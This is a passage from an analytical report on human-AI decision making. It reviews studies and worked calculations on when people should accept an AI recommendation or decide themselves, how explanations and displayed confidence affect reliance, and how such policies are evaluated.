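In the 0.60 band of the worked example, the odds that the model is right are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The person is right 70% of the time, which is odds of 2.33. Let a be the chance that the explanation looks sound when the model is right, and b the chance that it looks sound when the model is wrong. A sound-looking explanation justifies accepting only if a / b is above 2.33 / 1.5, or about 1.56. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the ratio is 1.125 and the model's chance of being right rises only to 63%, so the person should still decide the case. If b is 0.3 instead, the ratio is 3 and the chance is 82%, so the person should accept the recommendation.

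The next table gives the model's chance of being right in all three bands, with a = 0.9 throughout.

| Model confidence | Person right | Looks sound, b = 0.8 | Looks unsound, b = 0.8 | Looks sound, b = 0.3 | Looks unsound, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 85% | 96% | 90% | 98% | 73% |
| 0.80 | 76% | 82% | 67% | 92% | 36% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 63% | 43% | 82% | 18% |

With b = 0.3, the simple policy is the best one in every band. It gets about 918 of the 1,000 cases right on average, compared with 875 for the best confidence threshold. With b = 0.8, the same policy gets only about 865 right. The best policy in that case is to ignore the explanations except in the 0.80 band, and not to accept a recommendation there if its explanation looks unsound. This gets about 878 cases right, three more than the confidence threshold, but requires reading hundreds of explanations.

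All of this assumes that the person is equally accurate whether or not the explanation looks sound. With b = 0.3, 99 of the 150 explanations in the 0.60 band look sound, and the model is right in 81 of those cases. A person who is 70% accurate throughout would get about 69 of them right, so accepting the model's recommendations gains about 12 correct answers. But a clearly worded question may make the explanation look better and also help her answer correctly. If she would get 84 of the 99 right and only 21 of the other 51, she is still 70% accurate overall, but accepting the 99 recommendations loses 3 correct answers. Her accuracy may also fall if a bad explanation influences her after she has rejected it.

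The values of a and b must also come from cases with the same confidence. Suppose every explanation in the 0.95 band looked sound and every explanation outside it looked unsound. Over all 1,000 cases, a would be 570 / 860 = 0.66 and b would be 30 / 140 = 0.21, a ratio of about 3.1. But the explanations would add no information beyond the confidence, because all those within a band would look the same.

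### How people respond to explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations improve decisions when people can already see the model's confidence. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions, so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy. Each condition had about 100 people, who earned more for accurate answers.

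On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, above the AI's own 84%. When the system also highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, accuracy was 88%. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer made no statistically significant difference compared with showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

That average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The logic questions were an especially hard test because a researcher wrote an argument for every option and gave the arguments for wrong options the same tone and brevity as those for right ones. This kept b close to a by design. The setup is artificial, but a language model that produces fluent arguments for whatever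 answer it gives would create much the same problem.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people explanations for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People then agreed less often with the low-confidence recommendations, as intended, but rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the person then finds the right one, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

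Kim and colleagues tested explanations from a language model on 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing a response from a fictional model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and its response could include an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last column gives the ratio of the two agreement rates, a rough stand-in for a / b.

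| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised it for right answers and lowered it for wrong ones. The ratios are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible to begin with. Comparing the rows is more informative than looking at any single ratio.

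Which response is best also depends on how accurate the model is. In the experiment, people shown only sources were right most often, averaging 52.6%. If the same agreement rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would be right 69% of the time when shown only sources, 74% when shown both sources and an explanation, and 90% if they accepted every answer.

In a newer experiment, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers they had little hope of checking. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and the problems came from an engineering entrance exam in India. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, b can be calculated for each group from the published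 accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers judged right (a) | Wrong answers judged right (b) | a / b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.24 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.28 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 1.38 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.44 |

None of the ratios reaches the 1.56 needed in the 0.60 band. Even a ratio of 1.44 would raise the model's chance of being right from 60% to 68%, still below the person's 70%. Summaries had the lowest ratio of the four kinds of explanation, and they are what users of OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's reasoning models normally see.

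Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't clearly support this. People who saw the full reasoning were as accurate as those who saw both sides (60.4%, against 53.8% with no explanation). Compared with people who saw no explanation, they accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers but only 2 points more of the wrong ones. Each group judged at most 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points in the share of wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. The experiment does suggest that explanations give some information even to people who can't solve the problem, but too little to justify accepting a recommendation because of its explanation.

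The ratios may be low partly because people judge the reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately flawed chains of reasoning, in which people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. They also tended to accept chains with a missing step, apparently because they thought the step was too obvious to mention.

### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

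*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose a model's answer is that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either search for the path herself or trust the answer. If the model also draws the path, she can quickly trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. In the notation above, tracing the path keeps a near 1 and brings b near 0.

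The same kind of explanation can verify one answer and not another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify his birthplace. Highlighting the positive opening of a film review may correctly show why a model labeled the review positive, but a reader who checks only the highlights will miss the last line, which condemns the film. Drawing the path to one of three exits does little to show that it is the shortest, because a reader needs to see the shortest path to each exit to compare them. No explanation can verify a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that nobody can yet observe.

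A failed check is less useful than a successful one. If the model's path crosses a wall, the maze may still have a way out, so the model's answer may still be right and the person has to solve the maze from scratch to find out.

Even a very inaccurate model can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time but gives explanations that let people tell perfectly which of its answers are right. A person who is 80% accurate on her own accepts those answers and classifies the other 90% of the images herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

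Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the person and AI as a team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team outperformed both without verification, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The results fit the theory closely, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations enabled verification, and the results were already published, so the sorting is not an independent test of the theory.

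The worked example also shows that checking an explanation can be worthwhile even when it takes more effort than solving the case. In the 0.60 band with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, suppose the person checks all 150 explanations and solves only the 51 cases that fail. Let k be the effort of each check and c the effort of solving each case, both measured as fractions of the harm from one error. Compared with solving all 150 cases, she makes 11.7 fewer errors on average and saves 99c in solving, but adds 150k in checking. Checking is worthwhile when k is below 0.66c + 0.078. If c is 0.05, k can be as high as 0.111, more than twice the effort of solving. Checking is worth that much effort because the recommendations that pass are right more often than her own answers. When people already solve the cases well, a check mainly saves effort, and the theory fits better.

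### When people bother to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort and rewards of three options: solving the task alone, checking the answer, and accepting it unchecked. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as solving the task, a person has no new reason to check. Overreliance should therefore fall when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, or when a right answer is worth more.

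In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working without the AI were right 83.5% of the time on average. When the AI was wrong, the path it gave as its explanation went through a wall.

| What the researchers changed | Maze size | Following of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Added a highlighted path | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
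| Added a highlighted path | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Added a highlighted path | 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Highlighted the path instead of listing its steps in words | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Fell |
| Raised the bonus per right answer from 1 to 50 cents | 50 × 50 | Fell |

Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an improvement on the medium maze too, so their theory didn't predict how hard a task has to be for the improvement to appear. A fifth study measured how much pay people would give up to have the explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

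Highlighted and written paths contain the same information, and anyone who followed either to the end would find the wall. But written paths did no better than no explanation. So b depends on both what the explanation contains and how much effort the reader makes. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer.

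These explanations were ideal, however, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake and every right answer with a valid path. The studies therefore show what happens when checking gets easier, but not how often real explanations make mistakes visible. The mazes were also games with little at stake, and a doctor may weigh effort against accuracy differently.

### Testing both accounts on other cases

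The sources in the study by Kim and colleagues fit both accounts well. The links were real and mostly accurate, so a reader could verify an answer, but doing so took time. People who clicked a link spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who had links but didn't click. Clickers agreed with 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. Those who didn't click agreed with about 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, so they showed no sign of telling right answers from wrong. People chose whether to click, so the clickers may have been more careful to begin with. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, as we would expect from the cost-benefit account when checking about doubles the time.

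Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the sources' benefit on those answers. An explanation that seems complete may give people less reason to look further.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. In one response, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. A reader could catch this without knowing anything about South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation had such a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This supports the idea that easy checks help, but only three responses had contradictions, and people still usually accepted them.

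The cost-benefit account predicts that explanations have little effect on an easy task, so it doesn't explain the results for book reviews. In that task, unlike the other two, highlighting the AI's reasons raised participants' accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, although the highlights could not prove a review's overall verdict. Most people working alone correctly classified the reviews the AI got wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed obvious mistakes and learned to trust the AI less.

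Similar examples are a clearer exception to the verifiability argument. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people did two classification tasks, one with tabular data and one with text. Showing similar cases with known answers was the only kind of explanation that improved overall performance on either task. On the tabular task, which used a standard income-prediction dataset, people did worse when important features were highlighted than in the control condition. The incomes of two similar people can't verify a third person's income, but if both earn much less than the model predicts for the third, that is a reason to doubt the prediction.

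Fok and Weld's claim is too strong if it means that an explanation must verify the answer to be useful, because evidence that only shifts the odds can also improve decisions. They also describe verification as a matter of degree. Their argument is more convincing as an account of the large gains, since a check that nearly always exposes a wrong answer gives a very high a / b.

### Persuasive, faithful and checkable explanations

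A persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, which raises both a and b. It helps the policy only if it raises a by a larger proportion than b. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people rated how well Theta's explanations justified its answers at 5.52 out of 7 when the answers were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. A high rating was therefore almost no help in deciding whether to accept an answer.

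A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters to developers looking for faults, and it can sometimes help with a single decision. If a model diagnoses lung cancer because of a mark outside the lung, a faithful explanation would give a radiologist good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But a model can also reach a wrong answer by a plausible route, and a long list of its numerical weights may be faithful but impossible to use. Faithfulness is also very hard for a reader to judge. In an interview study by Kim and colleagues, many participants believed ChatGPT's explanations at least roughly described how it had reached its answers, but nobody can confirm this from the text alone.

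A checkable explanation lets the reader test the answer against something independent of the model, such as the walls of a maze, a reliable document or simple arithmetic. The explanation doesn't have to be faithful, meaning that it doesn't have to reflect how the model reached its answer. A model might guess an answer and construct a valid proof afterwards, and the proof would still establish that the answer is right. An accept-or-defer policy can use checkable explanations most directly, with a rule such as "accept if the cited page states the answer". The person still has to carry out the check, rather than just see that there is a link.

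*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes helping people understand a system's reliability from encouraging them to consider the evidence themselves. The second approach can go as far as requiring people to give their own answer before they see any advice (covered in the next section) or showing fact-checkers evidence without a verdict (covered in a later section).

A designer can measure whether any kind of explanation is good enough for a rule by collecting cases with known answers from one confidence band and asking people whether each explanation looks sound. The designer then counts how often they say yes when the model is right and how often they say yes when it is wrong (b). The 0.60 band has only 60 wrong answers, so the estimate of b would be imprecise. If b came out at 0.30, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 points, and even at the upper end, 0.42, the ratio of the first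 rate to b would be 2.1, above the required 1.56. If b came out at 0.50, the ratio would be 1.8, but the true b could be as high as 0.63, which would give a ratio of 1.43 and make accepting a mistake.

The measurement may not hold for the next version of the model. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to favour longer and more detailed explanations, so training on human ratings could make explanations of wrong answers look better without making the answers more accurate. That would raise b and lower the ratio.

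## What people do when they are shown a model's confidence

In experiments, people shown a model's confidence rely on the model more when its confidence is high and less when they feel sure themselves. This shift is gradual, so they follow neither a fixed threshold, as in Chow's rule, nor a strict comparison between its confidence and their own.

### Displayed confidence changes reliance more than accuracy

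In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) gave 72 crowd workers a nearly pure accept-or-defer decision. The workers saw eight attributes of a person, such as age and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 paid trials, they answered first, then saw some information about the model, and then chose either their own answer or the model's. Half of the workers saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

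People who weren't shown the model's confidence relied on the model about equally at every confidence level, while those who were shown it relied on the model significantly more when its confidence was above 80%. There was little difference below 80%, except perhaps a slight drop in reliance under 60%. The pattern was the same for participants who had to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer.

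However, final accuracy did not change significantly. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was more accurate in every confidence band, though its lead was smaller where its confidence was low, so the best confidence threshold would have been one low enough to accept all its answers. People were right to trust the low-confidence answers less, but their own answers in those cases were no better.

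Zhang and colleagues suggest that displayed confidence would help more if people knew things the model didn't. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status, the most important attribute, from one version of the model and telling people so. But that version was 83% accurate, compared with 84% for the full model, so knowing marital status gave people little advantage over it, and they relied on it about as much as on the full model. Each combination of conditions had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

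### Overall accuracy, confidence and accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of telling people how reliable a model is. The 272 participants judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000, and learned after each decision whether they were right. The model was right on 32 of the 40 scored cases.

One group saw the AI's confidence, and another saw its accuracy on similar cases. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the AI's errors. Each branch of the tree ends in a set of similar people, and the display showed the share of that set that the AI had classified correctly. The researchers chose the cases so that both figures were misleadingly high for half of the AI's eight errors and suitably low for the other half.

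The last three columns of the table compare the odds of following the AI with the odds in the group that saw only its recommendation. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| What people saw | Right decisions | AI right | AI wrong, figure high | AI wrong, figure low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommendation and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
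| Recommendation and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Recommendation and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. They also scored slightly above the AI's 80%, but even the better group beat the AI by only one case in 40, and the researchers didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance.

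Stating the overall accuracy raised the odds of people following the AI by about a third, whether it was right or wrong, as expected for a number that is the same in every case. The other two figures helped people reject wrong answers when they were low, but made people more likely to follow wrong answers when they were high. How much a display helps therefore depends on how many of the model's errors are made with high confidence.

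Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing people a model's accuracy on similar cases calibrates their trust slightly better than showing its confidence, but the difference between the two groups on wrong answers was not statistically significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), which presents the results to clinicians, makes a stronger claim, calling accuracy on similar cases "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original figures don't support this, because people shown accuracy on similar cases had nearly twice the odds of following confident errors as people shown only the recommendation.

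### The person's own confidence

People take their own confidence into account, as the comparison rule requires. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students looked for the missing panel in patterns of shapes. For each puzzle, they chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own.

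In 206 trials where the student and the AI gave different answers, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their own confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Over the four points from lowest to highest confidence, that would lower the rate from 81.8% to about 34%, close to the observed rate.

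Sticking with a confident answer helps only if the confidence is justified. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the 206 trials and that the students were right in 103 after seeing its answer, so the students would have done slightly better by always accepting it. Cohen and colleagues caution that resisting an AI is not the same as relying on it well. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small.

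### Models of human reliance

Designing an AI around this behaviour requires a formula for it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) starts from a model by Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in which a person keeps her own answer when her confidence is above a threshold τ and adopts the AI's answer otherwise. This is Chow's rule with the person and the AI swapped. If her confidence were calibrated and the AI were equally likely to be right on every case, the best τ would equal the AI's accuracy.

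Amin and colleagues keep the threshold but assume that a person whose confidence falls below it adopts the AI's answer with probability r. They set r to 1 minus the share of her confident cases in which the AI disagrees with her, because earlier experiments suggest that people lose trust in an AI mainly when it contradicts them on cases they feel sure about.

Suppose the person in the worked example is confident in 600 of the 1,000 cases and gets 540 of those right. On the other 400, she gets 265 right and the model gets 320 right.

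1. Under the simple threshold model, she keeps her answer in the 600 cases and adopts the model's in the 400, which gives 540 + 320 = 860 right answers.
2. If the model contradicts her in 90 of the 600 confident cases, r is 1 − 90 / 600 = 0.85. The expected total is 540 + 0.85 × 320 + 0.15 × 265, or about 852.
3. Suppose a new model gets 340 of the 400 unsure cases right but contradicts her in 240 of the confident ones. Then r falls to 0.60 and the expected total is 540 + 0.60 × 340 + 0.40 × 265 = 850.

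The new model is more accurate where she needs help, but she does slightly worse with it because she trusts it less. Amin and colleagues prove that a single model generally can't be best at both agreeing with people when they are confident and being accurate when they are not. They propose training two models, one for each purpose, and choosing which one's advice to show in each case. In tests built from real people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard AI.

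Those tests assumed that people follow the formula, which is only partly true. The students in the puzzle study still adopted the AI's answer in more than a third of the disagreements where they were most confident, whereas both models predict that confident people never do. Both models also omit the AI's displayed confidence, which Zhang and colleagues found changes how much people rely on the AI.

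Showing people an AI that agrees with them where they are confident is also risky, because it will endorse their confident mistakes. This adds no loss in the formula, since they would have kept those answers anyway. In practice, it could make them surer of a wrong answer and less likely to seek a second opinion.

### When exaggerated confidence helps

If people give an AI's advice too little weight, a designer could compensate by overstating the AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with two-choice questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, the same four kinds as in the alignment data described earlier. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own marker. The advice was actually the average response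 of an earlier group of people. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

With honest advice, people changed their response in only 35% to 56% of cases, depending on the task. Their accuracy rose from 63.7% to 75.5% on the painting task but only from 70.1% to 73.6% on the income task. On all four tasks, they would have been more accurate if they had always adopted the advice.

The researchers then trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice at all, and another to predict how far the person would move. They used these to find the display that should make people's final answers most accurate. If A is the log-odds of the AI's confidence in its recommended answer, the displayed confidence is

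1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the model's actual confidence. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, a confidence of 0.70 would appear as 0.85, and 0.90 as 0.98. The recommended answer never changes. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that exaggerated confidence improved people's final decisions in experiments on the four tasks.

This probably works because the advice was more accurate than the people, so pushing them towards it helped on average. Exaggerating confidence could harm someone who already uses it well, as the inflated labels in the first section did. With the same α and β, the 0.60 band of the worked example would appear as 0.75, above the person's own accuracy of 70%. People who discovered the exaggeration might also stop trusting the display. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

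### Learning from outcomes

Without a displayed confidence, people may not learn from experience where a model is reliable. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues saw the outcome of every case, but without the display they still relied on the model equally in every confidence band.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI's classifications were wrong. In two experiments, 105 and 118 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. Recovery rates were the same in both groups, so the labels were uninformative.

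| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Judged effectiveness, "high" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "low" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness, both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians treated the "high" patients more often and judged the drug more effective for them. In the first experiment, about 13 of the 30 "low" patients went untreated, so six or seven fewer would have recovered than if the physician had treated everyone. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but the physicians still judged it moderately effective for both groups.

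One reason may be that following the labels shaped the evidence the physicians saw. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated about 23 "high" patients and 11 "low" ones, and saw about 16 of the "high" patients and 8 of the "low" ones recover. To learn that the drug was useless, the physician had to compare recovery rates with and without it, but only six or seven "high" patients did not receive it. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it as more effective, except for the "high" patients in the first experiment.

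These experiments displayed labels without confidence scores, so they don't show how physicians would respond to such scores. The physicians also had no medical history and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI, so trusting it at first was reasonable. People tend to overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the AI didn't cause the whole overestimate in the second experiment, but it does seem to have caused the 20-point difference between the two groups of patients. An organization that relies on reviewers to notice a failing model should therefore compare the model's recommendations with outcomes itself, including in cases where nobody followed the recommendation.

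### Asking for an answer before the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are interventions that try to make people think about a case before they accept a recommendation. Some require a person to answer before seeing the recommendation, some delay it, and others show it only on request.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing, which is designed to make people think before accepting a model's recommendation, significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing them an explanation. But people tended to trust and like a design less the better they performed with it, so users may resist the designs that help them most. The benefits went disproportionately to people who have a high "need for cognition", or enjoyment of effortful thinking.

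Asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's also saves no labour, and it could replace overreliance with underreliance if they become attached to their first answer. The students in the puzzle study all answered first, so that study can't show whether doing so made them more stubborn.

### Matching the help to the task

Cohen and colleagues ran two more experiments comparing different kinds of help. In each condition, 20 students answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six of them.

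On the visual puzzles, students without an AI were right 24.6% of the time, while the groups that saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The highest-scoring group also saw the probability the AI assigned to each option, but the differences among the groups with an AI were not statistically significant. On verbal logic questions from a law school admission test, seeing the probabilities didn't help, as students who saw them scored 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations written by the AI raised accuracy to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

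The quality of the probabilities may explain part of this difference. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on the logic questions, while a specialised neural network usually spread its probabilities over several options on the puzzles. The experiments differed in their questions and models as well as in the type of task, so they don't justify a general rule such as "show probabilities for images and explanations for text". A designer would have to test the options on each new task, which takes time and cases with known answers.

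The puzzle experiment also shows how much useful information people can leave unused. The researchers applied a simple accept-or-defer policy to the responses of the 20 students who saw probabilities. The policy accepted the AI's answer when the top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the second, and kept the student's answer otherwise. It was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students. The researchers chose the threshold before seeing the students' results, but a test with ten puzzles is too small to show how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

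### Estimating when to trust as cases arrive

Another option is to give people a running estimate of whose answer to trust in each case. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) does this with an algorithm that learns by trial and error which choices turn out well in which circumstances.

1. It takes in the facts of the case, the AI's answer and the person's answer.
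2. It estimates which answer would bring the highest reward.
3. It marks each party's answer as one to trust if it matches that estimate, and as one to distrust otherwise.
4. After the decision, it uses the actual reward to improve its next estimate.

Henrique and Santos applied this to data from three earlier studies of people working with an AI. Following the indicator would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the people in those studies earned. This result, much like that of the policy applied to the puzzles, is evidence that the answers contained information people hadn't used.

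The indicator was not tested with live users, who might ignore it or follow it too readily, as they do with a model's confidence. Someone who always followed it would be leaving the decision to a second model, since the indicator depends on that model's estimate of the best answer. To learn, it also needs a reward after each decision, which many settings can't provide promptly.

### Telling people that the model deferred

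Most methods for learning to defer assume that it makes no difference what the designer chooses to tell the person about a deferred case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Volunteers search these photographs for animals, which may be distant or partly hidden. On a balanced set of images, individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%, while the oracle ceiling was 99.4%.

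Bondi and colleagues had each participant judge 80 images that the system had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions: the message stated that the AI had deferred, gave the AI's prediction, did both or did neither. People were significantly more accurate when the message stated that the AI had deferred but left out its prediction. The researchers suggest that sharing a prediction can do harm when a case is ambiguous.

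The choice of images probably made the predictions look more harmful than they usually are. The researchers chose 80 images with equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers, so the AI's predictions on them were no better than chance. In the worked example, the model is right on 60% of the deferred cases, so its answer could help someone who weighed it well. A designer who hides the prediction loses that information in order to avoid the errors it would cause.

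Announcing a deferral can also change which mistakes people make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which an inaccurate AI's predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse, and withholding those predictions partly offset the harm. But clinicians who were told that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, missing more cases that needed attention. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong.

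Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A rejector trained on answers people gave while working alone can't account for such a change in their mistakes. To estimate how accurate people will be on deferred cases, and which errors they will make, a designer needs to record their answers when they are shown the exact message the system will use.

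## How accept-or-defer policies are evaluated

A test of an accept-or-defer policy needs four accuracy figures from the same cases: the person alone, the model alone, the policy, and the oracle ceiling. The worked example gives these results.

| | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 805 |
| Model alone | 860 |
| Threshold policy | 875 |
| Oracle ceiling | 945 |

The policy gets 70 more cases right than the person does alone. Accepting every recommendation would gain 55, because the model is more accurate than the person. The policy adds 15 to that, and perfect routing would add 85, so the threshold achieves about 18% (15/85) of the possible gain over accepting everything.

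Another useful comparison is with a policy that defers the same number of cases at random. Deferring 150 random cases would give 0.85 × 860 + 0.15 × 805, or about 852 right answers. Choosing the cases by the model's confidence therefore gives about 23 more right answers.

### Why beating the person alone shows little

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time and people with an AI 69%, a gain of 14 points. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so involving people lowered accuracy by 4 points. On a bird identification task with the same design, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, better than either alone.

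An evaluation that doesn't test the model on its own can also hide how much help people failed to use. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Without that result, the model would appear to have had little to offer.

When the law or safety rules out automatic decisions, the right comparison is still a person deciding alone, because the choice is whether to give that person the model's recommendation.

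### Measures of reliance

The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the model's recommendation, is the simplest measure of how people used the advice, which accuracy doesn't show. It overstates reliance because people often reach the same answer as the model on their own. If the worked example consists of yes-or-no questions, the person and the model agree on 775 of the 1,000 cases before she sees any advice (both are right on 720 and both are wrong on 55). An agreement rate of 77.5% could therefore occur without any reliance.

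The switching rate avoids this problem by counting only cases where her first answer differs from the model's. It is the share of those cases in which she changes to the model's answer, so it doesn't separate good switches from bad ones.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that do. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where she corrects a wrong first answer after right advice / all cases where her first answer is wrong and the advice is right
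- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where she keeps a right first answer despite wrong advice / all cases where her first answer is right and the advice is wrong

In the worked example, only the model is right in 140 cases and only the person in 85. Suppose she switches in 98 of the 140 and keeps her answer in 51 of the 85. Her RAIR is 98 / 140 = 0.70 and her RSR is 51 / 85 = 0.60. She has switched in 98 + 34 = 132 of the 225 disagreements, a switching rate of 59%. If she never changes an answer that the model agrees with, her final number of right answers is

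720 + 140 × RAIR + 85 × RSR = 869

Averaging the two measures can mislead. Under the formula, a RAIR of 0.80 and an RSR of 0.60 give 883 right answers, but swapping the two values gives 872, although the average is 0.70 both times. RAIR matters more here because there are more cases where only the model is right than cases where only the person is.

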